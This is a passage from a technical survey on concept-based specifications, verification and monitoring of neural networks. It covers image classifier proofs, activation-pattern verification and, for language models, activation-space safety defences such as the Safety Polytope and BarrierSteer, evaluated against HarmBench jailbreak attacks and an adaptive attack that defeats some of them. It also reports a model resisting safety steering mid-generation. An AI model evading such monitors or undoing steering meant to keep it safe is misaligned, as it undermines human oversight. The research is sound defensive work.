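They drew the boxes in three ways, each time using the smallest and largest values on a set of images, as Cheng and colleagues did for their envelope.

| Images used to draw the box | Result for trucks and cars |
|---|---|
| All images that ResNet18 assigns to the class | Largest violations |
| Only those it assigns correctly | Smaller violations for every rule |
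| Groups that share a pattern of neuron activity (11 boxes for trucks, 10 for cars) | Smaller again overall, with different rules failing in different boxes |

The correctly classified images are a subset of the images used for the first box, so the second box lies inside the first, and its worst violation cannot be larger. Mangal and colleagues expected the second result because a network should follow more of the rules on images it classifies correctly. That may be true, but the experiment cannot show it.

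Three of the smaller boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, had no violations of any rule. Each contained a single input, because every lower limit equaled its upper limit. Proving a rule for one activation requires no solver, since running the network once would show whether the rule holds.

The researchers also checked CLIP itself as a classifier. They centred a box on the average image vector of each class and extended it by 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in each of the 512 dimensions. Even in the smallest boxes, the solver found a counterexample to every rule. The violation grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest.

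These boxes may also contain few real images. If the 512 numbers were independent and normally distributed, the chance of all of them lying within two standard deviations of their averages would be 0.9545⁵¹², or about 4 in 100 billion. The numbers are surely correlated, so the true share is higher, but the calculation shows how a box can exclude nearly all real images and still contain plenty of noise. To check that the boxes were realistic, Mangal and colleagues generated images from the average vector for cars and got recognisable car features, but this tests only the centre of the box.

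The paper concludes that proofs are possible even for large models, but that the properties hold only in small regions, as with local robustness. It attributes many of the violations to noise in the scope, the region being checked. Even a proof over a large region would not show whether ResNet18 uses "wheels" to recognise trucks.

### Patterns of active neurons

Geng and colleagues obtained much wider coverage by giving up named concepts. In the networks they study, each neuron computes max(0, Y) and is active if the output is positive and inactive if it is zero. A *neural activation pattern* specifies which neurons must be active and which must be inactive, and leaves the rest free.

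The pattern for the digit 1 is found by running every training image of a 1 through the network and counting how often each neuron is active. With a threshold δ of 0.99, the pattern requires a neuron to be active if it was active for at least 99% of the images, and inactive if it was active for at most 1%. A neuron that was active for 96% of the images may be either active or inactive, but it would have to be active if δ were 0.95. Lowering δ therefore adds conditions and makes the pattern harder to match.

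| δ | Test images of a 1 that match (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

The verifier Marabou proved that the network gives the label 1 to every input that matches the pattern with δ = 0.99, whether the input is a digit or noise. A pattern also makes the proof easier because it fixes the state of some neurons. For each of these neurons, max(0, Y) reduces to either Y or 0, so the verifier has only one case to check.

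Neighbourhoods of the training images, by comparison, covered no test images. The largest neighbourhood radius (ε) in the 2021 verification competition's MNIST tasks was 0.05, and any two images of the same digit are further apart than that. A pattern can cover new images because it defines a region by neuron activations, and two images with very different pixels can activate the same neurons.

The 84% is for the digit 1. For other digits, between 71% and 82% of test images match their digit's pattern at the same δ. A match is not always enough for a proof. Near one image of a 9, Marabou found an input that matches the pattern for 9 but that the network labels 4.

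Many of the conditions in a pattern are unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for *minimal* patterns, in which dropping any condition would break the proof. Their most thorough method removes each neuron's condition in turn, reruns the verifier, and restores the condition if the proof fails. A faster method removes random groups of conditions. A third uses altered images that fool the network to find the neurons where such an image differs from the class's pattern, because their conditions may be needed to exclude it.

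For the digit 4, the original pattern had 712 conditions and covered 75% of the test images. The thorough method reduced it to 506 conditions and raised the coverage to 97%, but required 712 runs of the verifier. The random method reached 94% coverage with 25 runs. Results for the digits 0 and 1 were similar, although the original pattern for 1 covered only 70% of test images here, compared with 84% in the earlier paper.

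The researchers also estimate that the region for the digit 4 grew by a factor of a billion. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and lengthening every side of a 784-dimensional box by 2.7% multiplies its volume by about a billion. The rise in coverage from 75% to 97% is the better measure.

The share of test images that a pattern covers can also differ from the share it covers of the whole region that matters. The aircraft network ACAS Xu has only a few inputs, so the researchers could measure how much a pattern covered of the full set of situations in which, for one type of encounter, the right advice is "weak left". Neighbourhoods of three example points covered 4% of that set. A pattern learned from the entire set covered 26%, and removing unnecessary conditions raised this to 32%.

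Larger networks still can't be verified this way. For VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers alone, the researchers could estimate patterns but not verify them. The patterns rejected every altered image the researchers made to fool the network, which is useful evidence but covers only the attacks they tried.

### What a pattern leaves out

A verified pattern for 1 guarantees that the network outputs "1" whenever certain neurons are active and others are not, but it does not guarantee that the image shows a 1. Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 that matches a pattern for 1. They attribute the mismatch to the label, since the digit also looks like a 1 to people. A person would have to look at the image to settle that, because the list of neurons doesn't show whether the label is right.

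For the same reason, an engineer cannot review a pattern before the proof and notice that it omits something important, as one could with "truck implies wheels > ears". A regulator cannot write a pattern in advance either, because it comes from one trained network, and retraining the network requires a new pattern. Geng, Wang and colleagues hope that shorter patterns will be easier to translate into rules people can read, but they leave that to future work.

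Other methods generate specifications that remain meaningful. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives specifications for networks that manage computer systems from existing algorithms for the same tasks. These specifications can apply to more than one network, and experts can check them against their knowledge of the field. This method works where a reasonable algorithm already exists, which is seldom the case for recognising trucks.

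Patterns of neuron activity thus work well for describing a large region on which a network behaves consistently, while concept rules express what people want from the network. The third way of drawing boxes for ResNet18 used patterns to choose the region and concepts to write the rule, but most boxes still violated some of the rules.

### Searching for an image that breaks the rule

Because proofs often fail, engineers may prefer to look for violations directly, as Dankworth and Schwalbe propose. Their method searches for the smallest change to a real image that breaks a concept rule, so any counterexample is an image and not just a list of 512 numbers.

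The rules have concepts on the left and outputs on the right, as in "red and octagonal implies stop sign". Any logical formula over concepts and outputs can be rewritten as a set of such rules. For example, "truck implies wheels" becomes "no wheels implies no truck".

An ordinary attack on a stop-sign classifier succeeds when the output is no longer "stop sign". It might do so by making the sign look grey to the network, and the network's answer would then be consistent with what it detects. An attack on the rule has to change the output while the probes still detect "red" and "octagonal". Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that every output that counts as a success for this attack also counts as one for the ordinary attack.

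They call this a reduced search space and expect the search to become more efficient. The theorem does not imply that, because points in a smaller space can be harder to find. Their argument about half-spaces is more promising. Each linear probe restricts the activations at its layer to one side of a flat boundary. A tool working backwards from the output can apply these restrictions as it reaches each layer and discard parts of the space early. They have not yet tested either idea.

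They also criticise the use of CLIP to define concepts. Captions can be ambiguous, and CLIP may confuse words for things that look alike, such as "circle" and "octagon". That would be a serious fault in a rule about stop signs, and probes trained on labelled images of octagons seem safer.

This kind of search can show that a rule fails. If it finds no failure, the rule may still fail, either near the same image or on quite different images. Starting from real photographs keeps the examples realistic but limits the search to images close to those photographs.

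### Why nobody can define "realistic inputs"

Engineers would like to prove that a rule holds for every image the system could plausibly meet. Mangal and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, because nobody knows how to describe such images mathematically without leaving some out or including noise. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same difficulty with handwritten digits. The researchers wanted to verify their rules for all "reasonable" inputs but could not define those inputs, so they used small neighbourhoods of test images instead. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a union of such neighbourhoods as the most common approach, and add that training sets are often too large to write into a specification.

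The problem seems deep, because a formula for realistic road scenes would run into the same obstacle as a formula for stop signs, on a larger scale. And even if we knew exactly how often each image occurs, we would still have to choose a probability cut-off. Camera noise can in principle produce almost any array of pixels, so "every image with a nonzero probability" would include nearly everything.

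Researchers have therefore tried to learn the set of realistic inputs from data. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed defining robustness over the images that a generative model can produce, instead of over neighbourhoods of a few examples. The verification competition now has such a benchmark, described by Ladner and colleagues. A generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a camera image of a vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Verifiers must prove that, for small ranges of the five numbers, the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator.

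Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, make the cut-off explicit. They train a flow model, an invertible network F that turns random points from a simple distribution into images. Because F is invertible, it gives every image x a probability density,

p(x) = c · p₀(F⁻¹(x)),

where p₀ is the density of the simple distribution. In most flow models, the factor c varies from image to image. Abu Zaid and colleagues restrict the design so that c is constant, which means that the most typical images are exactly those that come from the densest part of the simple distribution. They choose a distribution whose densest part is a region around zero with flat sides. An engineer can then select, say, the most typical 1% of images and describe them to a verifier with linear constraints.

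One experiment tested whether a digit classifier is always confident when it answers 7 or 8. The counterexamples were noise without the flow model, but with it they looked like a 7 and an 8, so they revealed a weakness that could matter in use. However, the images had only 10 by 10 pixels, and the selected set contained just 1% of the probability that the flow model assigns to all images of a digit. The researchers also proved a property that does hold, but only for part of that set.

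A learned definition does not remove the original difficulty either, because the flow model can be wrong about what is realistic. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), such a guarantee is only as good as the generative model behind it, though unrealistic counterexamples can show where that model needs more training. When a proof succeeds, there is no counterexample to inspect, so nothing reveals the realistic inputs that the model left out.

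A runtime monitor avoids the question of how many inputs a proof covers, because it only has to check each input as it arrives. Mangal and colleagues suggested using concept rules in this way, and Hu and colleagues tried it on ResNet18. For each new image, they compare every pair of the 18 concepts and measure whether the result is closer to the typical result for correct answers or for errors. They report detecting about 80% of both misclassifications and adversarial attacks.

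Even so, such a monitor could raise many false alarms. ResNet18 classifies 96.7% of RIVAL10's test images correctly, so it makes about 33 errors per 1,000 images. If the monitor flagged 80% of errors and 20% of correct answers, it would catch 26 of the 33 errors and raise 193 false alarms.

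## How are concept requirements imposed on language models?

A monitor can check ResNet18's output once, because the network gives each image a single label, but a language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on all the text so far. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats this as a series of decisions. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. Each kind of harm has a harm score, and the expected total score over the whole text must stay within a limit.

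Harm depends on context, so nobody can write that cost as a rule about tokens. The word "knife" is harmless in a recipe but may be part of a threat elsewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore learn the requirement from texts already labeled "safe" or "unsafe". They fit a boundary between the two groups in the space of activations and require the model's activation to stay on the safe side. Engineers wrote the rule about trucks themselves, but here they supply only the labels, and training produces both the concept map and the formula.

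People can still write rules for language models. In *GAVEL* (2026), Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues detect narrow elements such as "making a threat" and "payment processing" from activations, and let people combine them into rules that a monitor checks as the model writes. For example, a rule could flag text that contains both elements as possible extortion. *GAVEL* reports better precision than detectors trained on broad collections of misuse. The methods in the rest of this section learn the safe region from labels, and most also correct activations that fall outside it.

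### The Safety Polytope

A polytope is a region with flat faces, like a cut gemstone but in any number of dimensions. In Chen and colleagues' Safety Polytope, each face, or *facet*, comes from one linear inequality. A small network called the concept encoder first turns the activation h into a longer list of 16,384 numbers, f = max(0, Wh + c), where W is a learned matrix and c a learned vector. The activation counts as safe if

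φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K,

where φₖ is a learned vector and ξₖ a learned threshold. Each facet is thus a linear probe on f, and the requirement is that no probe exceeds its threshold.

Training uses a *hinge loss*, which penalizes an example unless it is on the correct side of the boundary by at least a margin m. Let vₖ = φₖ · f − ξₖ be the amount by which an example exceeds the threshold of facet k. A safe example adds max(0, m + vₖ) to the loss for every facet. With m = 1, a safe example that is 0.4 below a threshold adds 0.6, and one that is 1.5 below adds nothing. An unsafe example adds max(0, m − vₖ) for a single facet, because one kind of harm is enough to make a text unsafe. The training procedure usually picks the facet that the example violates most, but reassigns some examples so that they are not concentrated in a few facets. Another penalty pushes most of the numbers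 in f to zero, in the hope that each remaining number will represent something specific.

The labels in the experiments on attacks are coarse, because each response has one label, which Chen and colleagues copy to every token in it. If a harmful answer begins with "Here is", the activations for those two words count as unsafe too. This may help a detector react early, since the activations also reflect the request. It also lets a facet learn anything that tends to accompany harmful answers, a weakness common to probes in general.

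### The nearest safe activation

When an activation h violates the requirement, Chen and colleagues look for the safe activation h′ closest to h in L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries). The model computes the next token from h′ instead of h, and the procedure repeats for every token.

Suppose that an activation has two numbers, that there is no concept encoder, and that the only constraint is

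0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ ≤ 0.5.

At h = (0.5, 0.5), the left side is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is 0.2 above the limit. Lowering h₂ by one unit reduces the left side by 0.8, compared with 0.6 for h₁. The smallest total change that meets the requirement therefore lowers only h₂, by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and gives (0.5, 0.25). Changing only h₁ would mean lowering it by a third of a unit. With straight-line distance, the nearest safe point would be (0.38, 0.34), which changes both numbers.

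In practice, the method approximates this correction by taking 100 gradient steps on a loss that adds the distance moved to a penalty for each violated facet. In the example, let the penalty be λ times the violation. Lowering h₂ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the distance and takes 0.08λ off the penalty, so if λ is below 1.25, the loss is lowest when h₂ stays where it is. The safe region is convex in the space of f, but the concept encoder can make it nonconvex in the space of h, so a gradient search can stop at an unsafe point or at a safe point that is not the nearest.

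So Chen and colleagues have no proof that a corrected activation satisfies the requirement. They do cite a bound on how many labelled examples are enough to learn a polytope to a given accuracy, which grows with the number of facets and the inverse square of the margin. But the bound assumes that a polytope can separate safe from unsafe examples perfectly, which they consider hard to verify. Even if that assumption held, the bound would limit how often the polytope misclassifies similar data, but would not cover the text a model writes after a correction.

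### Results on three models

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three small open models, mainly with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and of attacks meant to make models comply. They trained each model's polytope on responses to the three attacks that worked best on that model, and tested it on nine attacks. For comparison, they trained a plain neural classifier of the same size on the same activations and steered with it in the same way. The attack success rates below are averages over the nine attacks.

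| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the polytope | 91.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy of the plain classifier | 97.3% | 92.9% | 87.6% |
| Attack success, no defence | 12.9% | 55.8% | 27.6% |
| Attack success, steering with the polytope | 0.3% | 3.3% | 11.8% |
| Attack success, steering with the plain classifier | 5.1% | 40.5% | 16.4% |

The plain classifier is the better detector on all three models, but it works less well for steering. On Ministral, steering with it raised the success of one attack from 48% to 74%. A likely reason is that steering moves activations to regions where neither classifier had training data, and a classifier's accuracy on real activations is a poor predictor of its accuracy there. Without the concept encoder, average attack success on Ministral over seven of the attacks was about 52% instead of 1.7%, but removing the encoder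 made no real difference on Qwen2.

The average for Qwen2 combines very different results. Eight of the nine attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time, but the ninth, an adaptive attack that Chen and colleagues had kept out of training, succeeded every time, with or without the defence. On the other two models, steering reduced the same attack's success rate from 60% to 2% and from 100% to 14%.

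Steering changed every model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most 0.1 points. But when Chen and colleagues made Ministral refuse instead, by replacing each token the polytope flagged with the word "Sorry", its MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the polytope must have flagged many ordinary exam questions. Such false alarms seem to do less harm with steering, because a small correction need not change the answer.

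A model can have a low attack success rate and still give poor answers. Chen and colleagues observed that steering can produce incoherent text under many attacks, especially on Ministral. This text counts as a successful defence because it contains no harmful instructions.

### Do the facets match harms that people can name?

To find out what the facets had learned, Chen and colleagues trained polytopes with 50 facets on BeaverTails, a collection of about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm. They trained with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", then calculated the mutual information between each facet and each category, which measures how much the facet's score reveals about whether a text belongs to the category. Without the concept encoder, one facet had mutual information above 0.93 with eight categories. With the encoder, facets more often had high mutual information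 with only one category.

These scores are relative, however. Chen and colleagues divided each category's values by the highest one, so every category has a facet with a score of 1, even if that facet reveals little about the category.

They also masked words in texts about child abuse and measured how much each facet's response changed. One facet responded mainly to bullying and less to violent terms, another mainly to sexual content and less to terms for abuse, and a third to kidnapping. This is some evidence of specialization, but people gave the facets these names after training, and the matches are loose. Many facets rarely respond to anything in the training data. A regulator could not use the second facet as a definition of sexual content, and nobody can review the facets in advance, which is also true of patterns of neuron activity.

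Accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. For Llama2, polytopes trained on single categories were right 94% of the time for privacy violations but 75.5% for misinformation, where guessing would give 50%. Misinformation may be harder because a false sentence can look just like a true one.

### Boundaries shaped like cones

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) explicitly links constraints to named harms by training a separate set for each BeaverTails category. It replaces the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of mostly zeros from which it can reconstruct the original. With this encoder, two flat constraints were the best choice for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B had required between 5 and 25 randomly initialized constraints per category.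 On that smaller model, using two constraints instead of five lowered accuracy for child abuse from 93% to 83%.

They also change the shape of the boundary. A cone has a tip a, an axis φ of length 1 and an opening angle θ. A point z is unsafe if the direction from the tip to z lies within θ of the axis, that is, if

(z − a) · φ − |z − a| cos θ > 0.

If a cone has its tip at (0, 0) and axis (1, 0), the point z = (1, 1) lies 45° from the axis. With θ = 60°, the left side is 1 − 1.41 × 0.5 = 0.29, so z is unsafe. With θ = 30°, it is 1 − 1.41 × 0.87 = −0.22, so z is safe. At θ = 90°, the cosine is zero and the cone becomes the flat boundary of the polytope. A cone can therefore fit unsafe examples that cluster around one direction without also excluding everything beside them.

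When Uehara and colleagues trained one model on all categories together, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and the polytope 94.0%. They attribute the polytope's lower score to constraint vectors of unequal length, which the cones rescale to length 1, so the shape may not explain much of the gap. A third version with cylinders, which also rescales the vectors, reached 95.0% even though most of its cylinders had shrunk to a radius of zero. However, the polytope missed the smallest share of unsafe examples, 5.2%.

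All of this concerns classification of texts like those in training. Uehara and colleagues also tried a polytope as a filter on 482 prompts to Qwen2-1.5B. The share of harmful requests blocked rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, but the share of helpful answers allowed fell from 96.5% to 89.3%. They did not steer a model with cones, attack it or test its general abilities.

### Barrier functions

The polytope's correction is slow because it needs many gradient steps for each token. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces these steps with a formula from control theory. On Qwen2-1.5B, its method, BarrierSteer, adds 2.4 milliseconds to each token it corrects, compared with 191 milliseconds for the polytope.

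A *control barrier function* b gives every state of a system a number, which is zero or more in the safe region and negative outside it. A controller must keep

rate of change of b ≥ −αb,

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that b is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and α is 0.5 per second. Four metres away, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. One metre away, the limit is 0.5, and at the wall it may not approach at all. If the condition holds at every instant, a robot that starts on the safe side never crosses the wall.

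In BarrierSteer the state is the activation, and each barrier is a small neural network trained on safe and unsafe activations, so the boundary can curve. As in the polytope experiments, every token inherits the label of its response. The "movement" is the difference between the activations at two consecutive tokens, u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. If a barrier is negative at hₜ, the method finds the movement u closest to u₀ that satisfies

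∇b(hₜ) · u ≥ −αb(hₜ),

where ∇b is the direction in which b grows fastest. It then uses hₜ₋₁ + u in place of hₜ.

The earlier constraint corresponds to the barrier b(h) = 0.5 − 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂, with ∇b = (−0.6, −0.8). If the previous activation is (0.4, 0.5) and the current one is (0.5, 0.5), the movement (0.1, 0) lowers b by 0.06, to −0.2. With α = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, the movement must instead raise b by at least 0.002. Adding 0.062 × ∇b to the movement meets this requirement and gives an activation of about (0.463, 0.450), where b is −0.138. The violation is smaller, but the activation is still unsafe. With α = 1, the same calculation gives (0.344, 0.292), where b is 0.06 and the activation is safe.

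To enforce several barriers at once, Tran and colleagues combine them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb_K(h))).

B is a smooth function that is never larger than the smallest barrier, so if B is at least zero, every barrier is too. With κ = 10 and two barriers whose values are 0.3 and 0.5, B is 0.287.

Tran and colleagues prove that each update satisfies the barrier condition for B. If activations also move as their local model assumes, a safe activation stays safe and the violation of an unsafe one shrinks exponentially. That model treats the step from one token to the next as a short stretch of smooth motion, although consecutive activations may be far apart. The proof covers only B, which can differ greatly from the barriers it combines, depending on κ. In an experiment with 14 barriers, they set κ to 0.01, which makes B roughly the average of the barriers minus 264.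 B is then positive only if the barriers average more than about 264, while training only requires them to be at least zero on safe text, so the theorem can hardly explain the experiment's good results.

### What BarrierSteer did to the text

Tran and colleagues trained on 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and tested on 80 others. The table gives attack success rates for nine attacks used in training and for an adaptive attack used only in testing.

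| Model | Nine attacks: no defence | Polytope | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | Polytope | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

The polytope does much worse here than in Chen and colleagues' tests. The new behaviours may explain part of this, since they held out attack prompts for testing but not whole behaviours. With BarrierSteer, the nine attacks almost never succeed, but more than half of the adaptive attacks on Gemma still do, and their success rate varied widely between runs.

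The same automatic classifier labelled the training responses and judged the test responses. The rates therefore measure how often that classifier labels a response harmful, and its systematic errors would affect both training and testing.

The direction of the correction seems to matter more than its timing. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues used BarrierSteer's barriers to decide when to intervene, but replaced its correction with one of two fixed ones. Attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time with one and 12.5% with the other, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer.

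A larger α makes the model safer but less useful. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 56% to 38%. Tran and colleagues describe general ability as preserved at α = 0.01. That is true of MMLU, but Qwen2's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Several other steering methods produced almost the same drop, as did using a tenth of the usual α, so the cause may be the test set-up rather than the size of the correction.

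In the experiment with 14 barriers, each barrier was trained on one category of harm, such as copyright or violence. Without steering, 22.8% of Qwen2's responses were harmful. All 14 barriers together reduced this to 0.9%, but a single barrier reduced it to 4.7% on average, across all the categories. This is good for safety, but it makes the barriers harder to interpret, because a barrier trained on copyright that also prevents threats is probably detecting something broader than copyright.

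### Will the text become unsafe later?

A barrier applies to the current activation, although its copied labels make it partly a forecast. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, make the forecast explicit by looking for activations from which a language model will go on to write offensive text. They use *reachability analysis*, a method from robotics that finds all the states from which a system will later enter a failure region. For a car, these include states where it has not yet hit anything but can no longer stop in time.

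They measure offensiveness with a classifier trained on tweets. If p is the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive, the safety score is ℓ = 0.5 − p, and failure means ℓ ≤ 0. The value of an activation is the lowest score that the text will reach from that point on:

V(zₜ) = the minimum of ℓ over the current and all later tokens.

Suppose p is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 after four successive tokens. The scores are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, so V is already −0.3 at the first token, when the text still looks harmless.

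This definition requires each text to have only one possible continuation. Karnik and Bansal therefore assume that the model always picks the most likely token, whereas chatbots often choose at random among likely ones. They also use only the last token's activation at one layer, which leaves out much of what the model retains about earlier text, so two texts could share that activation and continue differently. By definition, a negative V means that offensive text is inevitable, but the experiments use a neural network's estimate of V.

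When the network monitored Llama2-7B, it flagged 98% of the responses that turned out offensive and passed 75% of the others. It warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. On BeaverTails, 14% of this model's responses are offensive. At that rate, the monitor catches about 139 offensive responses and raises 215 false alarms in every 1,000 responses. A simpler version, which learned only whether the finished response was offensive, flagged 96% of the offensive responses and passed 84% of the others, but usually warned later. The Safety Polytope flagged nearly everything, passing fewer than 1% of the inoffensive responses.

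When V is low, Karnik and Bansal steer the model by trying small random changes to the activation and keeping the one with the highest estimated V. On prompts that had led to offensive responses, 54% to 85% of the new responses were inoffensive, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 40% for the polytope. The same tweet classifier defined the failure region and judged these responses, so the results show that steering lowers that classifier's score. Steering can also make the text worse, as when Llama2, after one correction, asked how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

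### A safe activation can still produce unsafe text

Tran and colleagues state in their appendix that BarrierSteer does not give a worst-case safety guarantee. One reason is that finite data cannot determine which of all possible activations are safe. The other is what they call a "latent–semantic safety gap": the later layers and the choice of tokens can still turn an activation into harmful text even if the barrier counts it as safe. For example, a barrier at layer 20 constrains the input to layer 21, but the proof does not cover how the model turns that input into text.

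Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove that a controlled activation stays at least a fixed distance from the boundary, whereas BarrierSteer aims only to keep it from crossing. Their penalty grows without limit as the activation approaches that distance. The theorem holds for an idealized continuous-time transformer, within a region where the controller has enough influence. They state that it applies to this model and a toxicity score, not to the behaviour of a deployed language model. In 150 simulations of a two-token transformer, no run crossed the boundary, but 1.3% came closer than the guaranteed distance. The simulation updated the control at intervals, while the theorem requires continuous updates.

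The later computation can also counteract a correction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the topic of a question. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still active. Smaller models did so less often. McKenzie and colleagues point out that such resistance could protect a model against hostile steering but also undo steering meant to keep it safe.

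## Does an accurate probe detect the concept it is named after?

The proofs, monitors and corrections described so far depend on probes, which engineers usually judge by their accuracy on examples not used in training. High accuracy shows that a probe detects something correlated with the concept's label. A "horse" probe could be detecting horses, or it could be detecting grass, fences or hay.

### Probes that have never seen the concept

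In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a probe can do without the concept. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each kind they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. Then they built a second probe, which for horses works like this:

1. Run the first probe on further images that contain no horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as horses.
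2. Label these 50 mistakes "horse", and train the second probe to tell them from 50 ordinary images without horses.
3. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which contain horses.

The second probe's training data contain no horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions for each concept were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on *spurious correlations*, meaning features that help predict a concept but are not necessary for it.

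The experiment probably overstates the problem. The first probe was used to select the second probe's training images, so what it had learned about horses affected the selection. If it detected long legs and brown coats, it would pick out images of cows and deer, and a second probe trained on those images would learn legs and coats too. The procedure itself therefore produces some of the similarity. Even so, the 74% result shows that nobody can tell from a score in the seventies whether a probe's training images contained the concept.

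### Why 100 images cannot fix a direction

All the ordinary probes classified their training images perfectly, and the size of the activations explains why. For an image of standard size, this layer of ResNet50 produces 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions, or 100,352 in total. To give training image i a chosen score tᵢ, the probe's weights must satisfy

v · zᵢ + b = tᵢ.

Fitting a linear probe to chosen scores for 100 images means solving 100 linear equations in 100,353 unknowns, which are the probe's weights and bias. Unless the activations happen to make the equations linearly dependent, a solution exists for any choice of scores, so the probe can fit any labelling of the images, even one made by tossing a coin. In two dimensions, a straight line can divide three points in every possible way, unless they lie on one line. No straight line can separate the four corners of a square by label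 if each pair of opposite corners has its own label. For 100 images, 99 dimensions are enough to fit every labelling, with the same exception for linear dependence.

A probe can easily reach perfect accuracy on its training images whenever an activation has more numbers than there are training images. Such accuracy is therefore no evidence that the probe detects the concept it is named after. Cheng and colleagues required perfect training accuracy of their probe for right bends.

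The training loss doesn't determine the direction either. It is convex, but once v and b separate the examples, doubling both always lowers the loss. It therefore has no minimum, and the weights grow without limit. The direction they approach depends on the training algorithm. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, while Adam, another common algorithm, gives noticeably different weights. Since a concept requirement depends on its concept map, changing the algorithm can change what the requirement means.

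### Three measures besides accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three other ways to judge a probe. For *hard accuracy*, they keep the object in each test image but replace the background with a random image that does not contain the concept. For example, a horse probe should still detect a horse when the new background is a kitchen.

The *segmentation score* measures where the probe's evidence comes from. Each position contributes the sum of its weights times its activations, plus an equal share of b, and these contributions add up to the probe's score. The segmentation score is the fraction of the positive contributions that comes from inside the object's outline.

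| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained to match outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Both changes | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

Ordinary probes beat guessing by 33 points on normal images but by only 5 when the object is pasted onto a random background. Such images are unlike the network's training data, so some of the drop may come from the encoder rather than the probe. Even so, a drop this large is hard to explain if the probes mainly detect the object.

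The segmentation scores are weaker evidence against the probes than they seem, because some objects cover only 1% of the image and each position in such a late layer also carries information about its surroundings. The contribution maps are still useful for finding particular faults. They showed that probes for "building" often rely on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky.

The third measure, *augmentation robustness*, is

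R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / |Δz|,

where v has length 1 and Δz is the change in the activation when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or replaces the background. If the change doesn't affect the probe's score, R is 1. Ordinary probes scored between 0.94 and 0.99, which sounds excellent. But a direction chosen at random in 100,352 dimensions would score about 0.997, because almost any two directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular. The measure can help to compare probes, but a high value doesn't show that a probe has found its concept.

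A probe that uses the same weights at every position has far fewer weights to fit and can't rely on where things usually are. Sharing weights this way improved accuracy and hard accuracy by only about two points each. Training on outlines helps more with random backgrounds, but it greatly reduces ordinary accuracy and only works for concepts that have an outline.

### A good detector can be a poor direction

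Even without misleading backgrounds, a classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the concept. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and wheels add 1 to the first and nothing to the second, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). The image's brightness is added to both numbers, whether or not there are wheels. An image with wheels and a brightness of 0.7 has the activation (1.7, 0.7), and an image without wheels and a brightness of 1.5 has (1.5, 1.5).

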